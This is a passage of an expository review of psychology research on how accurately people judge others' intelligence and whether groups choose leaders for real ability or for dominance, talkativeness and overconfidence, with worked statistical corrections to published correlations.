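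Behavioural measures of influence avoid asking the same people to rate both intelligence and leadership. In the shipwreck task, a researcher can compare the group's joint ranking with the list each member made alone, and see whose list the group moved towards. This requires no leadership ratings, so a halo effect can't inflate the result. If the members also took an intelligence test beforehand and rated one another's intelligence, the researcher can compare how well measured and perceived intelligence predict influence in the same groups, without combining figures from unrelated samples.

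Such studies still can't show what caused what. If the group adopted most of Anna's list and also thought her clever, they may have formed that opinion before she influenced them or after. Collecting ratings before anyone has taken the lead helps a little, but a confident manner in the first two minutes could still produce both the high ratings and the later influence.

Experiments can settle the direction of causation because the researcher decides who gets the supposed cause. To test whether a role makes people look clever, researchers can assign roles at random. Ross (1977) did this with a general knowledge quiz between a questioner and a contestant. In one condition the questioners wrote their own questions, which let them choose subjects they knew about, and in the other they read out questions that a previous questioner had written. Afterwards everyone rated their own and their partner's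 general knowledge, then rated both again after taking a written test. Because the roles were random, questioners as a group had no real advantage in knowledge, so any consistent difference in how knowledgeable they seemed must come from the role.

Researchers can test the opposite direction by changing how able someone appears without changing his ability, for instance by having him speak with more or less confidence, and seeing whether the group follows him more when he seems more able. They can also tell a group its members' real test scores. If groups want ability but have trouble seeing it, influence should then shift towards the high scorers. If influence stays with whoever sounded cleverest, the group was following the impression of ability.

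## How accurately people judge each other's intelligence

To find out whether intelligence shows in people who aren't leaders, psychologists give them an intelligence test, film or photograph them, and ask strangers to rate their intelligence. The strangers never see them lead, so any accuracy must come from other cues.

### Strangers judging from film

People's ratings of each other's intelligence correlate with test scores. Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004), in *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, tested 600 people and filmed each of them in 15 episodes, such as introducing themselves, telling a joke and solving a logical problem. Strangers' impressions of intelligence strongly predicted the test scores. How a person read short sentences was a particularly good predictor. Although someone reading aloud contributes no ideas of his own, he has to recognise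 the words and put the stress in the right places, which is hard to do without understanding the sentence.

A single episode was a less dependable guide. Impressions of a person's personality and intelligence had an average consistency of only .43 across episodes. Judges also disagreed with one another, mainly because they interpreted the same behaviour differently or had seen different episodes.

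For *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, Carney, Colvin and Hall filmed male-female pairs of students getting to know each other for five minutes, and gave the students the Wonderlic test. They showed clips of 30 of these students to 334 judges. Each judge watched ten students and placed each in one of five IQ bands, from "93 and below" to "127 and above". The correlation between a judge's guesses and the test scores averaged .22.

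Longer clips didn't make judges more accurate. Accuracy was .24 after five seconds and .21 after the full five minutes, though only 24 judges saw the whole conversation. Which part of the conversation the judges saw mattered more. Accuracy was .11 for clips from the first minute, .30 for the third and .26 for the fifth. Carney and colleagues had expected this, because strangers are awkward at first and only later behave like themselves. If the same is true of a leaderless group, members' impressions are least accurate just when somebody first takes charge.

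The same judges were much better at judging extraversion. Their accuracy for that trait averaged .42, and it rose from .22 after five seconds to .55 after five minutes. So watching someone chat for longer tells people a good deal more about how outgoing he is and apparently nothing more about how intelligent he is. (Small talk may be partly to blame, since it gives nobody a hard problem to solve.)

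### One judge and many judges

In *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021) measured the intelligence of 88 men with eight tests. They also filmed the men reading newspaper headlines that contained foreign words or complicated facts, miming two words, and trying to make the experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Sixteen women watched the films and rated each man's intelligence. An individual woman's accuracy was .22, after a correction for errors in the tests, and the accuracy of the women's average rating was .34.

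Averaging cancels part of the judges' individual errors. If one judge's accuracy is *s* and the ratings of any two judges correlate at *a*, then

accuracy of the average of *k* judges = *s* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*))

If a single judge's accuracy (*s*) is .22 and the correlation between two judges' ratings (*a*) is .3, the average of three judges has an accuracy of .30. The average of 16 judges has an accuracy of .38, close to what Driebe and colleagues found. Adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above .40, because judges share some mistakes. Published accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of judges.

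In their second study, Driebe and colleagues organized speed dates for 763 first-year psychology students, who met an average of three partners for three minutes each and rated each partner's intelligence. The students also took a vocabulary test. Their scores correlated only .12 with their partners' average ratings of them. The drop from .34 is partly due to having three raters instead of 16, and a vocabulary test measures general ability less well than eight varied tests do. But the raters also had to take part in the conversation while judging, as members of a discussion group do.

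### Judging from photographs

*Assessing the accuracy of perceptions of intelligence based on heritable facial features* (Lee, Hibbs and colleagues, 2017) tested how accurately people judge intelligence from photographs, which show no speech or movement. The photographs were of 1,660 twins and siblings from Australia and the United States, most about 16 years old at the time. Groups of 7 and 14 research assistants rated how intelligent each face looked, and the average ratings correlated .15 with IQ.

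That correlation is low compared with earlier research. Carney and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis by Zebrowitz and others in which individual judges' ratings of faces, without averaging, correlated .19 with measured intelligence. Small studies may have overestimated the relationship. The correlation across the 1,660 faces is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak.

Among identical twins who grew up together, the twin with the higher IQ didn't tend to have the more intelligent-looking face. Since such twins share their genes and their home, this suggests that the raters' accuracy comes from something families share. It might be genes or childhood nutrition, or it might be clothes and grooming, which reflect a family's circumstances.

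| What the judges had | Study | Accuracy | Chance of picking the more intelligent of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a conversation, one judge | Carney and colleagues | .22 | 57% |
| Film of three tasks, one judge | Driebe and colleagues | .22 | 57% |
| Film of three tasks, average of 16 judges | Driebe and colleagues | .34 | 61% |
| Speed date, average of about three partners | Driebe and colleagues | .12 | 54% |
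| Photograph of the face, average of 7 or 14 judges | Lee and colleagues | .15 | 55% |

### What gives intelligence away and what only seems to

To find out why judges are right or wrong, researchers use a method called a *lens model*. They code specific behaviours or features (cues), such as how fluently a person speaks, and correlate each cue with people's test scores and with the judges' ratings. A cue that correlates with both helps judges rate accurately. One that correlates only with the ratings misleads them, and one that correlates only with the test scores is information they miss.

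The photographs of the twins are a clear example of cues that mislead:

| Feature of the face | Correlation with rated intelligence | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | .34 | .01 |
| Upturned mouth | .25 | .00 |
| Wide-open eyes | .12 | .01 |
| Tall face | .11 | .06 |
| Large nose | .09 | .04 |
| Wide-set eyes | .08 | .06 |

The raters relied most on attractiveness and a hint of a smile, neither of which was related to IQ. The features that did correlate with IQ had little influence on the ratings, and the correlations were too weak to have helped much. Wide-set eyes accounted for about 3% of the relationship between IQ and ratings, and the overall shape of the face for about 11%, so most of the raters' modest success remains unexplained.

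Speech is far more informative. *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence* (Gifford and Reynolds, 2001) related measured intelligence to 13 cues that judges could hear or see. Five of the cues accounted for nearly half of the variation in test scores, so a judge who gave each of the five the right weight would reach a correlation of about .7. That estimate is probably too high, because weights chosen to fit one set of people usually work less well on another. Real judges are still much less accurate than this, so people seem to reveal much more about their intelligence than others notice.

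One reason is that judges trust the wrong cues. In Gifford and Reynolds's data, as Driebe and colleagues point out, people who spoke fluently seemed more intelligent but didn't score higher on the test. In the films of the 88 men, the women also thought the funnier men were more intelligent, but funniness had a slightly negative correlation with measured intelligence (−.14), and the true correlation could easily be zero.

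Other beliefs are more accurate. In *Who's smart?*, Murphy, Hall and Smith Lebeau (2001) asked 211 students how an intelligent person behaves, and the students expected a steady gaze and talking with the hands. People who look at their partner, respond to what the partner says and have a self-assured expression tend both to score higher on tests and to seem more intelligent. The self-assured expression matters for leadership because it could win people influence whether or not they are able. Although it correlates with test scores, a group that follows its most self-assured member is not necessarily following its most intelligent one.

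### Sound, picture and text

Gifford and Reynolds also varied the format in which judges encountered people. Some judges watched film with sound, some only listened, some watched without sound and some read a transcript. Measured intelligence was related much more strongly to what judges could hear than to what they could see, and judges also relied more on sound. Those who only listened were more accurate than those who also saw the picture. Seeing people could reduce accuracy if judges relied on attractiveness, as raters of the photographs did.

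Transcripts also leave out appearance, but people who read only transcripts of conversations have failed to judge intelligence accurately. This may be because a transcript preserves a person's vocabulary but not their pauses, stress or pronunciation, and because ordinary speech tends to look clumsy in print.

Hearing people speak also affects how intelligent they seem, apart from any effect on accuracy. Time's *How to Ace an Interview* describes an experiment by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and a colleague in which students gave short pitches to employers. Professional recruiters and prospective employers rated the candidates as more intelligent when they heard a pitch than when they read it, and adding video made no further difference. The published paper, *The Sound of Intellect*, cites similar evidence that people are better at guessing what someone is thinking or feeling when they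 hear the words than when they read them, and that seeing the speaker as well doesn't appear to help.

### Trying to look intelligent

People who want to lead have a reason to seem clever that the strangers in most of these studies lacked. If people can fool observers by acting clever, judgements in real groups might be much less accurate than judgements of people who are just chatting.

Murphy (2007), in *Appearing smart*, tested this. Students discussed a set topic in pairs for five minutes on camera, and Murphy privately told some of them to come across as intelligent. Everyone took an IQ test. Afterwards the partners rated each other's intelligence, and other people rated it from the recordings. (Press accounts disagree about the size of the sample. Business Insider's *Here's a science-backed trick to convince other people you're smart* gives 82 college students, with 20 people watching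 the recordings, while Fox News' *Trying to fake intelligence doesn't work, research says* gives 182 graduate students.)

People who watched the recordings rated the students who were trying to look intelligent as more intelligent than the others, but the students' conversation partners rated both groups about the same. Looking at the partner while speaking was the most effective behaviour. It correlated with IQ, students could do it deliberately, and it raised their ratings. According to Dean, in *How To Look More Intelligent Using Only Your Eyes*, speaking for longer, looking self-assured and being responsive also made students seem more intelligent, but they didn't use these methods of their own accord.

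Surprisingly, the viewers judged IQ more accurately among the students who were acting than among those who weren't. The two results are compatible because accuracy is the correlation between ratings and IQ, which wouldn't change if acting raised everyone's rating by the same amount. For accuracy to rise, the more intelligent students must have gained more from acting than the less intelligent ones did. The Wall Street Journal's *How to Look Smarter* (2015) attributes the greater accuracy to the risk that people who try to seem clever will expose what they don't know, for example by misusing a long word, and so magnify other signs of low intelligence.

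So competition for the role of leader needn't make ability harder to see, and may make it easier, for people watching a recording. But the partners generally couldn't judge each other's intelligence, and in a leaderless group the members' own opinions determine who leads. The partners had a harder task because they were also thinking about what to say next. They may also have been no worse than any single viewer, since each student had one partner but many viewers. Under the same assumptions as before, the average of 20 viewers' judgments is about 1.7 times as accurate as one viewer's judgment.

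### Who judges well

*The good judge of intelligence*, a German study by Heine, Zimmermann, Leising and Dufner in the journal *Intelligence*, examined how people differ in their ability to judge others' intelligence. In April, Hedrih (2026) reported on the study in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*. The researchers showed 198 people, most of them students, one-minute films of 50 others reading out a weather report, describing a recent pleasant experience, explaining the word "symmetry" or acting in a short role-play. The judges rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale. They and the people in the films had all taken the same three ability tests.

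Some people were consistently better judges than others. Judges were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at recognizing emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Empathy, openness and curiosity about other people made no difference to accuracy. Good judges paid more attention to how clearly a person spoke and to the vocabulary and substance of what he said, which were related to intelligence in these films.

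The effects are small. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum post about the study, reports correlations of .23 or below, and a comment on the post gives about .21 for the correlation between judges' own intelligence and their accuracy. At .21, the more intelligent of two judges is also more accurate 57% of the time. In a meta-analysis of 38 samples with 2,988 people, Murphy and Hall (2011) found a similar correlation of .19 between intelligence and skill at reading emotions and intended meanings. This makes the German result more believable, although the skills are different.

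Women may judge intelligence slightly more accurately than men, but the evidence is mixed. Carney and colleagues found an accuracy of .25 for women and .18 for men, a difference that could be due to chance, and Heine and colleagues found no difference.

### Comparison with the benchmarks

The correlation between judged and measured intelligence should be about .32 if people can recognize intelligence in others and groups follow those who seem intelligent, and about .11 if people only infer intelligence from leadership. Both figures assume perfectly reliable measures, so the accuracy results need correcting for measurement error before they can be compared with these figures.

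For film, a single judge's .22 becomes about .40 if two judges' ratings correlate at .3, as assumed above. On the same assumption, the .12 from the speed dates becomes about .16, or somewhat more after correcting for errors in the vocabulary test. For the photographs, the raters' averages had a reliability of .60 in one group and .82 in the other, so the .15 rises to between .17 and .19. The results from film are closest to .32, and those from live meetings and photographs are closer to .11.

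But .11 is too high a benchmark for testing whether leading alone makes people look clever, because it describes people who have seen one another lead. If nothing else made a person look intelligent, strangers who had seen no leading would judge no better than chance. Murphy's conversation partners and the people who read only transcripts did fail to judge accurately, but strangers who watched films, looked at photographs or met on speed dates did better than chance. Leadership therefore can't be the only source of perceived intelligence, and this conclusion is about as firm as any in this field. Leadership may still add to the impression once somebody has taken charge.

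It's harder to tell whether ability itself is visible or a third factor makes people seem both clever and leader-like. A third factor alone implies an accuracy of .19, well within the range of the results. The 95% confidence interval for the average of Driebe and colleagues' 16 judges runs from .14 to .51, so even the best result from film is compatible with both explanations. Research on cues has also identified fluency and a self-assured manner as plausible third factors. The studies favour the view that ability is visible, but only moderately, and they are consistent with many people merely sounding clever.

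The judges in these studies were told to rate intelligence, not to choose a leader, and had nothing to gain or lose from the result. Members of a group may hardly think about intelligence when they decide whose suggestion to adopt. But a group at work sees evidence that a viewer of small talk doesn't, such as whether someone's last idea succeeded. People use such evidence well. Mercier (2026) found that participants could accurately predict another person's arithmetic performance from information about that person. Accuracy in a working group could therefore be higher than in these studies if the task reveals who is right, and lower if members can judge only by one another's manner.

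## Small-group studies that measured ability as well as influence

A few researchers have tested people's ability, put them in groups and recorded who gained influence, so they don't need to combine correlations from unrelated studies.

### Perceived competence as the link between ability and leadership

Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, studied 347 business students at an academic assessment centre, where students do exercises like those employers use to observe job candidates. They proposed that intelligence and *self-monitoring* both help people become leaders by making them seem intellectually competent. Self-monitoring is the skill of noticing how one comes across and adjusting one's behaviour to the situation.

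The study's model fitted the data well. According to Prüfer, who reviews the study, intelligence predicted who emerged as leader, and perceived competence accounted for the effects of both intelligence and self-monitoring. We would expect this if ability is visible and groups follow people who seem able. But self-monitoring is different from reasoning ability, so some students apparently came across as clever because they were good at presenting themselves.

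A good fit is weaker evidence for a model like this than it appears to be. To test the model, researchers specify which variables affect which others, calculate the correlations this implies, and compare them with the observed ones. In an invented example, test scores correlate .30 with perceived competence and .18 with leadership, and perceived competence correlates .60 with leadership. A model in which ability affects perceived competence, which in turn affects leadership, fits perfectly, because it implies a correlation of .30 × .60 = .18 between test scores and leadership.

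A model with the second arrow reversed, so that leading makes people look competent, produces the same three correlations if ability also affects perceived competence directly. Its paths are .18 from test scores to leadership, .56 from leadership to perceived competence and .20 from test scores to perceived competence. This model needs three arrows instead of two, so a statistician might prefer the chain for its simplicity, but simplicity isn't evidence of what happened first. A third model, in which talkativeness raises both perceived competence and leadership, could fit just as well.

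Leading a discussion can't raise a person's intelligence, so leadership can't be the cause of higher test scores. It is unclear, though, whether perceived competence leads to leadership or the other way round. Rubin and colleagues rightly conclude only that perceived competence might be an important mechanism.

### Dominant people and the first answer

A more direct way to test whether people can gain influence merely by seeming competent is to study a trait that makes them look more capable than they are. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, chose dominance, the tendency to be assertive and forceful. Dominant people regularly gain a lot of influence in groups, even though most theories of groups hold that this takes superior abilities as well as forcefulness. Anderson and Kilduff suspected that dominant people behave in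 ways that make others think they have such abilities.

*Survival of the loudest* (Paton, 2009) describes their two studies. In one, 68 students in groups of four planned an imaginary non-profit organization on camera. The members then watched the recordings and rated one another's influence and competence, and independent judges rated them too. Both members and judges thought the most outspoken people were more intelligent. But a planning task has no right answer, so the outspoken students may really have had better ideas.

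The other study used a task with right answers. Teams of four, 100 students in all, competed for $400 by solving maths problems from the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools. The students privately reported their SAT maths scores, which gave a measure of ability close to the task. Those who spoke up most got the highest ratings for both leadership and mathematical ability, even when their SAT scores didn't justify it. The most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two groups were equally good at maths.

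Fellow members, outside observers and research staff all rated dominant people as more competent than others of the same ability. The outside observers had no stake in the group and hadn't deferred to anyone in it, so the effect can't come only from members justifying their own deference. Anderson and Kilduff also counted behaviours that signal competence. Dominant people showed more of these behaviours, and peers gave higher competence ratings to people who showed more of them.

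Influence seems to have depended largely on answering first. According to The Team W's psychology blog series *100 Things You Should Know About People*, the group's final answer to 94% of the problems was the first one anyone proposed. The series also reports that the dominant members were the ones who spoke up first.

The 94% doesn't show that the groups were gullible, however. People often wait until they have solved a maths problem before they speak, and others can check the solution. If 90% of the first answers were right, a group that kept all of those and rejected 60% of the wrong ones would still end up with the first answer 94% of the time. To judge how carelessly the groups decided, one would need to know how often the first answers were wrong.

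Since dominant students were no better at maths than the others, the study is good evidence that people can gain influence without greater ability. It is much weaker evidence about whether ability also helps, because two equally dominant students might well differ in influence if one is better at maths. Being seen as competent explained only part of dominant people's influence, as Prüfer notes, so they may have gained some of it because nobody objected.

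### Attempts to lead and their success

Prüfer measured what people did instead of relying on leadership ratings. She took the approach partly from research on baboons. When a baboon walks away from the sleeping site, either enough of the others follow or it gives up and comes back. Setting off and being followed are separate events, and different traits might predict each.

She ran two studies with groups of four strangers. One had 392 participants, nearly all students, and the other had 380. Everyone took an intelligence test with verbal, numerical and figural problems. In the first study, the groups then answered 15 estimation questions with four options each, such as how tall a person in a picture was. Anyone who wanted to answer went up to the screen, proposed an option and explained why it might be right. The other three each held up a green card to accept the proposal or a red one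 to reject it, and two green cards made it the group's answer. In the second study, the groups answered 12 questions about surviving in the wilderness, such as whether to take off one's boots and pack before fording a fast river. They discussed each proposal before voting.

The number of proposals a person made measured his initiative, and the share that the group accepted measured his success. Neither measure depends on anyone's opinion of who led. A member might vote for a proposal because the speaker seemed like a leader, but then the speaker has gained influence. With ratings, a person can get credit for leadership without changing any of the group's decisions.

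Prüfer chose questions that people would find hard to answer with certainty. In trials beforehand, most people accepted the correct answer for only five of the 15 estimation questions and four of the 12 survival questions when someone proposed it. Voters therefore had to go by the speaker's reasons or manner. The correlations, averaged over both studies, were:

| Trait | Number of proposals | Share of proposals accepted | Leadership ratings |
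|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test score | .14 | .13 | .18 |
| Self-rated competence at the task | .23 | .02 | .25 |
| Extraversion | .13 | −.03 | .31 |
| Dominance | .17 | .01 | .34 |
| Narcissism | .14 | .00 | .26 |
| Competence as judged from a photograph | .03 | .03 | .07 |

Extraverts and people who thought they were good at the task made more proposals, but groups were no more likely to accept their proposals. Intelligent people made more proposals and had a larger share accepted. Prüfer found the same pattern when she analyzed all the traits together, using the data from both studies. Followers apparently responded to something that goes with intelligence and were not especially impressed by extraversion or confidence.

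The effect is small: with a correlation of .13, the more intelligent of two people has the higher acceptance rate 54% of the time. It's also less secure than it looks from the combined figures, because the correlations for intelligence were significant only in the first study, at the fairly strict 1% level Prüfer used in her table. The evidence would be more reassuring if the result were also clear in the second study, whose open discussions were more like a real meeting.

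Several features of the design probably made the correlations smaller. In the first study, the most active member of each group made an average of only 6.4 of the 15 proposals, compared with the 5.8 expected if proposals were spread among members at random. Much of the variation in initiative was therefore luck. If people's choices to speak were otherwise independent, lasting differences between them would account for roughly 40% of the variation in the first study and 30% in the second. Correcting the correlation of .14 for this chance variation raises it to about .24.

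The payments also encouraged groups to accept most proposals. In the first study, every member earned €1 if the group accepted a correct answer and €0.25 if it rejected a wrong one. If a voter thinks a proposal has a chance *p* of being right, accepting it is worth *p* euros on average and rejecting it 0.25 × (1 − *p*), so accepting pays better whenever *p* is above 20%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. So although the average member had 70% of his proposals accepted, this doesn't show that people deferred to the speaker. (In the second study the figure was 83%.) When groups accept most proposals, members can't differ much in how often theirs are accepted.

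It is less clear why intelligent people succeeded more often. They may have been right more often, but Prüfer accounted for the accuracy of people's proposals when predicting success, so intelligent people may also have explained their answers better.

### Why confident people still had more influence

Extraversion and confidence could still gain people real influence despite these results, because success here is the share of a person's proposals that the group accepted. At an acceptance rate of 70%, someone who makes six proposals gets about four accepted, while someone who makes three gets about two. The first person decides twice as many of the group's answers, even though the group is no more likely to accept any one of his proposals.

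This largely reconciles Prüfer's results with those of the maths study. In the maths study, dominant students offered more answers and groups nearly always took the first one, so offering answers was almost the same as having influence. Dominant people in Prüfer's studies also put themselves forward more often, but they succeeded at the same rate as everyone else. Groups can ignore a speaker's dominance when they judge proposals and still adopt mostly dominant people's ideas, because those are mostly the ideas they hear.

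The main disagreement is about perceived competence. Anderson and Kilduff hold that dominant people gain influence partly because others overestimate their abilities. If so, voters in Prüfer's studies should also have accepted a larger share of dominant people's proposals, but they didn't. One possible reason is that her participants had to vote on every proposal, which made them consider it. In an ordinary discussion, a group can adopt a suggestion simply because nobody objects, and people may be less likely to object if they think the speaker is competent.

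### Leadership ratings compared with behaviour

Prüfer also asked the group members to rate one another as leaders. The ratings correlated .72 with the number of proposals a member made and .24 with the share of those proposals that the group accepted. Members tended to see as leaders those who made many proposals, and it mattered less whether the group accepted them.

Some people were also rated higher than their proposals can explain. If extraversion affected ratings only by leading people to make more proposals, its correlation with ratings would be .13 × .72, or about .09, but it was .31. For dominance, the expected correlation is .12 and the actual one is .34. For intelligence, they are .10 and .18. The gap between the expected and actual correlations is therefore larger for extraversion and dominance than for intelligence.

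This is what we would expect if people's ideas about leaders influence their ratings, but it isn't proof. Extraverts might have partly earned their ratings by leading in ways other than making proposals, such as encouraging quieter members or keeping the discussion going. Each person's total score also included a self-rating, so extraverts may have scored higher partly because they saw themselves as leaders. But the shipwreck study had a similar result. Prüfer points out that narcissistic students there got higher leadership ratings from their partners without getting their opinions adopted.

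Ratings can therefore exaggerate how much influence people get from just acting like a leader. They may not understate the importance of intelligence, since test scores correlated slightly more strongly with ratings (.18) than with either measure of behaviour. The .18 correlation was also close to the uncorrected average of about .16 in the 2004 meta-analysis, which suggests that Prüfer's groups weren't unusual.

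The results for photographs suggest that looking competent is not enough. At least 29 outsiders rated each participant's face for competence, and their average ratings were unrelated to intelligence (.01) and almost unrelated to anything that happened in the groups. A competent-looking face did little for participants when others could hear them give reasons, though it may help a stranger seen only on a poster.

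### Speaking time

How much a person talks is one of the best-known predictors of who becomes a leader. Some researchers have argued that only the amount of talking matters, not its quality, which they call the *babble hypothesis*.

MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, thought that earlier research had not properly tested whether people who talk more are more likely to become leaders. Some experiments were unlike real discussions because they restricted how participants could communicate or denied them reliable information. Studies of more natural groups often ignored differences in personality, ability or role that could affect both talking and leadership. The team recorded speaking time for 256 students in 33 groups and found that, after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender, people who spoke more were more likely to emerge as leaders.

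Leading might also make people talk more. Once a group treats someone as its leader, the others ask him questions and wait for him to sum up, so he talks more. Economists call this kind of problem *endogeneity*. Speaking time still had an effect after a statistical adjustment for this. Such adjustments rest on assumptions that are hard to check, so they are less convincing than an experiment in which researchers decide who talks more.

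Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, in *Signaling with babble?*, found much the same in 38 teams. According to LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), the 198 students met on Zoom for a simulated climb of Mount Everest, in which each member had information the others lacked, such as weather forecasts or details of the climbers' health. The researchers measured speaking time from recordings, and the students ranked one another by how much they had led. Those who spoke more ranked higher. Members could also tell how much the others had spoken. Men and women who spoke equally were about equally likely to emerge as leaders.

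In what LSU calls a controlled experiment, the researchers assigned the students' roles at random, but the students decided how much to say. Each student also had different information about the task, so one who spoke for longer may have shared more facts that the team needed and deserved his ranking.

Both studies leave open whether the content of speech matters. MacLaren told PsyPost, in *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), that the researchers might not yet have found a good way to quantify what people say without relying on observers' opinions. He also wondered whether speaking time itself matters or only accompanies behaviours that do, such as interrupting, posture or changes in pitch. Accounting for intelligence doesn't solve the problem of measuring content, because a test score doesn't measure how good someone's suggestions were during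 the task. For example, a student of average intelligence who has been climbing may have more to contribute to a plan for Everest than the most intelligent person on the team.

### Talk as a channel for ability

Speaking time predicts leadership even with intelligence held constant, but this doesn't establish whether talk competes with ability or is one of the ways ability leads to influence. Intelligent people may become leaders partly because they have more to say.

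Prüfer's figures can illustrate why, with the number of proposals standing in for speaking time. Proposals correlated .72 with leadership ratings, test scores correlated .18 with ratings, and test scores correlated .14 with proposals. The standard formula for holding a third variable constant is:

partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

where variables 1 and 2 are the pair of interest and variable 3 is the one held constant. With intelligence held constant, the correlation between proposals and ratings falls from .72 to .71. It hardly moves, because intelligence explains so little of the variation in either.

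It is more informative to hold proposals constant, which lowers the correlation between intelligence and ratings from .18 to about .12. About .10 of the original .18 (.14 × .72), or more than half of the link between intelligence and leadership ratings, could have come from intelligent people making more proposals. This is possible even though the amount people contribute appears to be a far stronger predictor that barely depends on intelligence.

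Part of the effect of talking on leadership therefore reflects ability, but probably only a small part, because people talk a lot for many reasons. In Prüfer's studies, the number of proposals was about as closely related to dominance as to intelligence, and more closely related to self-rated competence, which had almost nothing to do with intelligence (.08). In the maths study, dominant students gave more answers but were no better at maths. One of the researchers in the Everest study says in LSU's article that speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence but may be a better sign of dominance.

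At a correlation of .14, whichever of two people makes more proposals is also the more intelligent 54% of the time, so a group that judged intelligence by contributions would do little better than chance. Following the people who contribute most can still make sense, because a group needs proposals and an intelligent member who stays silent doesn't help it.

### How student samples affect the comparison

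Almost all participants in these studies were students, whose ability varies less than the general public's. Their personalities probably vary about as much as other people's, because universities hardly select for dominance or extraversion. This biases comparisons of ability with personality in favour of personality.

The bias is probably modest in Prüfer's studies. If her students had 83% of the normal spread of ability, as in the American colleges mentioned earlier, the correlations of .14 and .13 would rise to about .17 and .16 in the general population. Both would still be below the .23 correlation between self-rated competence and the number of proposals.

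The bias could be larger in the maths study, because the measure of ability was an admissions test. If the students' SAT maths scores had half the normal spread, a correlation of .40 between mathematical ability and influence in the general population would shrink to about .21 among them. With 100 students, the observed correlation could then fall anywhere from about 0 to .40 by chance alone. The study could easily have missed a considerable effect of ability, though this doesn't weaken its finding that dominant students seemed better at maths than they were.

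Range restriction can't explain why dominance and confidence affect who leads at all. In groups of similar ability, members differ mostly in how readily they speak, so it's unsurprising that this decides who leads.

The groups also had little chance to find out who was good at the task. Members worked together only briefly, and Prüfer never told them whether the answers they had accepted were right, so someone who talked confidently but was wrong throughout faced no consequences.

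## Experiments on confidence and on how leaders are chosen

Dominant students in the maths study seemed better at maths than they were, but no researcher had made them dominant, so other differences between them and their partners might explain their influence. Experiments that change only how able someone seems can rule out such differences. To show that a leader's real ability improves a group's results, researchers have to assign leaders of differing ability to groups, without letting the groups or the leaders choose.

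### Overconfident people and their status

Overconfidence means rating one's own ability or performance higher than a test shows it to be. Researchers can use it to separate apparent ability from real ability. Suppose two people each get 60% of the questions in a quiz right, but one thinks he got 60% and the other thinks he got 80%. If their group respects the second man more, his knowledge of the quiz topics can't be the reason.

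Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, proposed that people overrate themselves partly because it raises their status, roughly the respect and influence others give them. In three of their six studies, overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. Some of these studies were experiments, and others observed people in more natural conditions. Observers mistook overconfidence for superior competence when they had no information to the contrary.

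This result has had little independent checking. FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the research, by Mayiwar and others in 2026, and records it as successful. But they repeated only the fifth study, which tested whether people who want status are more overconfident. They were, with standardized coefficients of .19 and .31 for two measures of wanting status. This helps explain why people are overconfident, but doesn't show whether overconfidence gains them status. The database lists no replication of the three studies on that question.

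### Overconfident job candidates

In *Playing the trump card*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a real hiring process. A consultancy in the Netherlands was assessing 76 candidates for a leadership position, using interviews, role-plays and tests. The candidates also answered 24 general knowledge questions, such as how many days a hen needs to incubate an egg (14, 21 or 28), and said how sure they were of each answer, from 33% for a pure guess to 100%. The researchers measured overconfidence by how much surer candidates were of their answers than their number of correct answers would predict.

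Overconfident candidates got higher marks from the consultants for "leading and deciding". The article gives the correlation as .35 in the text and .27 in a table, so the more overconfident of two candidates had the higher mark about 60% of the time. However, overconfidence was unrelated to a candidate's average mark across all the qualities assessed (.05), and overconfident candidates got lower marks for organizing and executing (−.33). The article's abstract describes the result as a link with hiring recommendations, which overstates it, because the consultants apparently didn't find overconfident people better candidates overall. The candidates also took the quiz at the end of the assessment day, so feeling that the day had gone well may have made some of them surer of their answers.

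In another of the five studies, 140 students each gave a five-minute talk to a panel of two, as if applying for a leadership job. The panel gave overconfident students somewhat higher marks for gestures, eye contact and other non-verbal behavior (a correlation of about .19). Their marks for what they said and how clearly they said it were no higher, and the difference in overall marks could easily be due to chance. Overconfident students also stayed in a better mood after the talk. Ronay and colleagues suggest that overconfidence protects people from stress and so helps them look like leaders, but warn that their data can't firmly establish this.

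### The same video with a strong or weak résumé

Ronay and colleagues then took the first 30 seconds of 120 of these talks, removed the sound and paired each video with a strong fake résumé for some viewers and a weak one for others. The viewers, 725 people recruited online, rated how confident, competent and suitable for a leadership job the students seemed. Since the footage was the same in both conditions, the students' real ability and manner couldn't explain any difference in ratings between the two conditions.

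The average suitability rating was 4.92 on a six-point scale with a strong résumé and 3.58 with a weak one. A student who was one standard deviation more overconfident than average was rated only about .07 to .11 points higher, so the résumé made more than ten times as much difference. The comparison somewhat favors the résumé, because the researchers designed the résumés to differ, and half a minute of silent film gives a confident person little chance to impress.

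Ronay and colleagues manipulated only the résumés. They measured the students' existing overconfidence, so the slightly higher ratings might come from something associated with it, such as age, since the overconfident students were somewhat older. The effect of the résumé is clearly causal, so making someone seem more capable makes people more willing to pick him as a leader.

Because the résumés were invented, the viewers were responding only to apparent ability. They may still have cared about real ability, since a résumé is normally decent evidence of what a person can do. Viewers who cared only about finding the ablest leader would have responded in the same way.

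Viewers also rated the students in the footage as more confident when the résumé was strong (5.00 on a seven-point scale) than when it was weak (4.42), although the students moved and gestured identically in both cases. So a person can seem confident partly because observers already believe that person is competent.

These data also help show how much the correlation between perceived competence and leadership depends on who supplies the ratings. Among videos with the same kind of résumé, ratings of competence and suitability correlated at .83. The correlation is only about .3 when the competence ratings come from viewers who saw one résumé and the suitability ratings come from viewers who saw the other. Nearly all the viewers in the two groups were different people.

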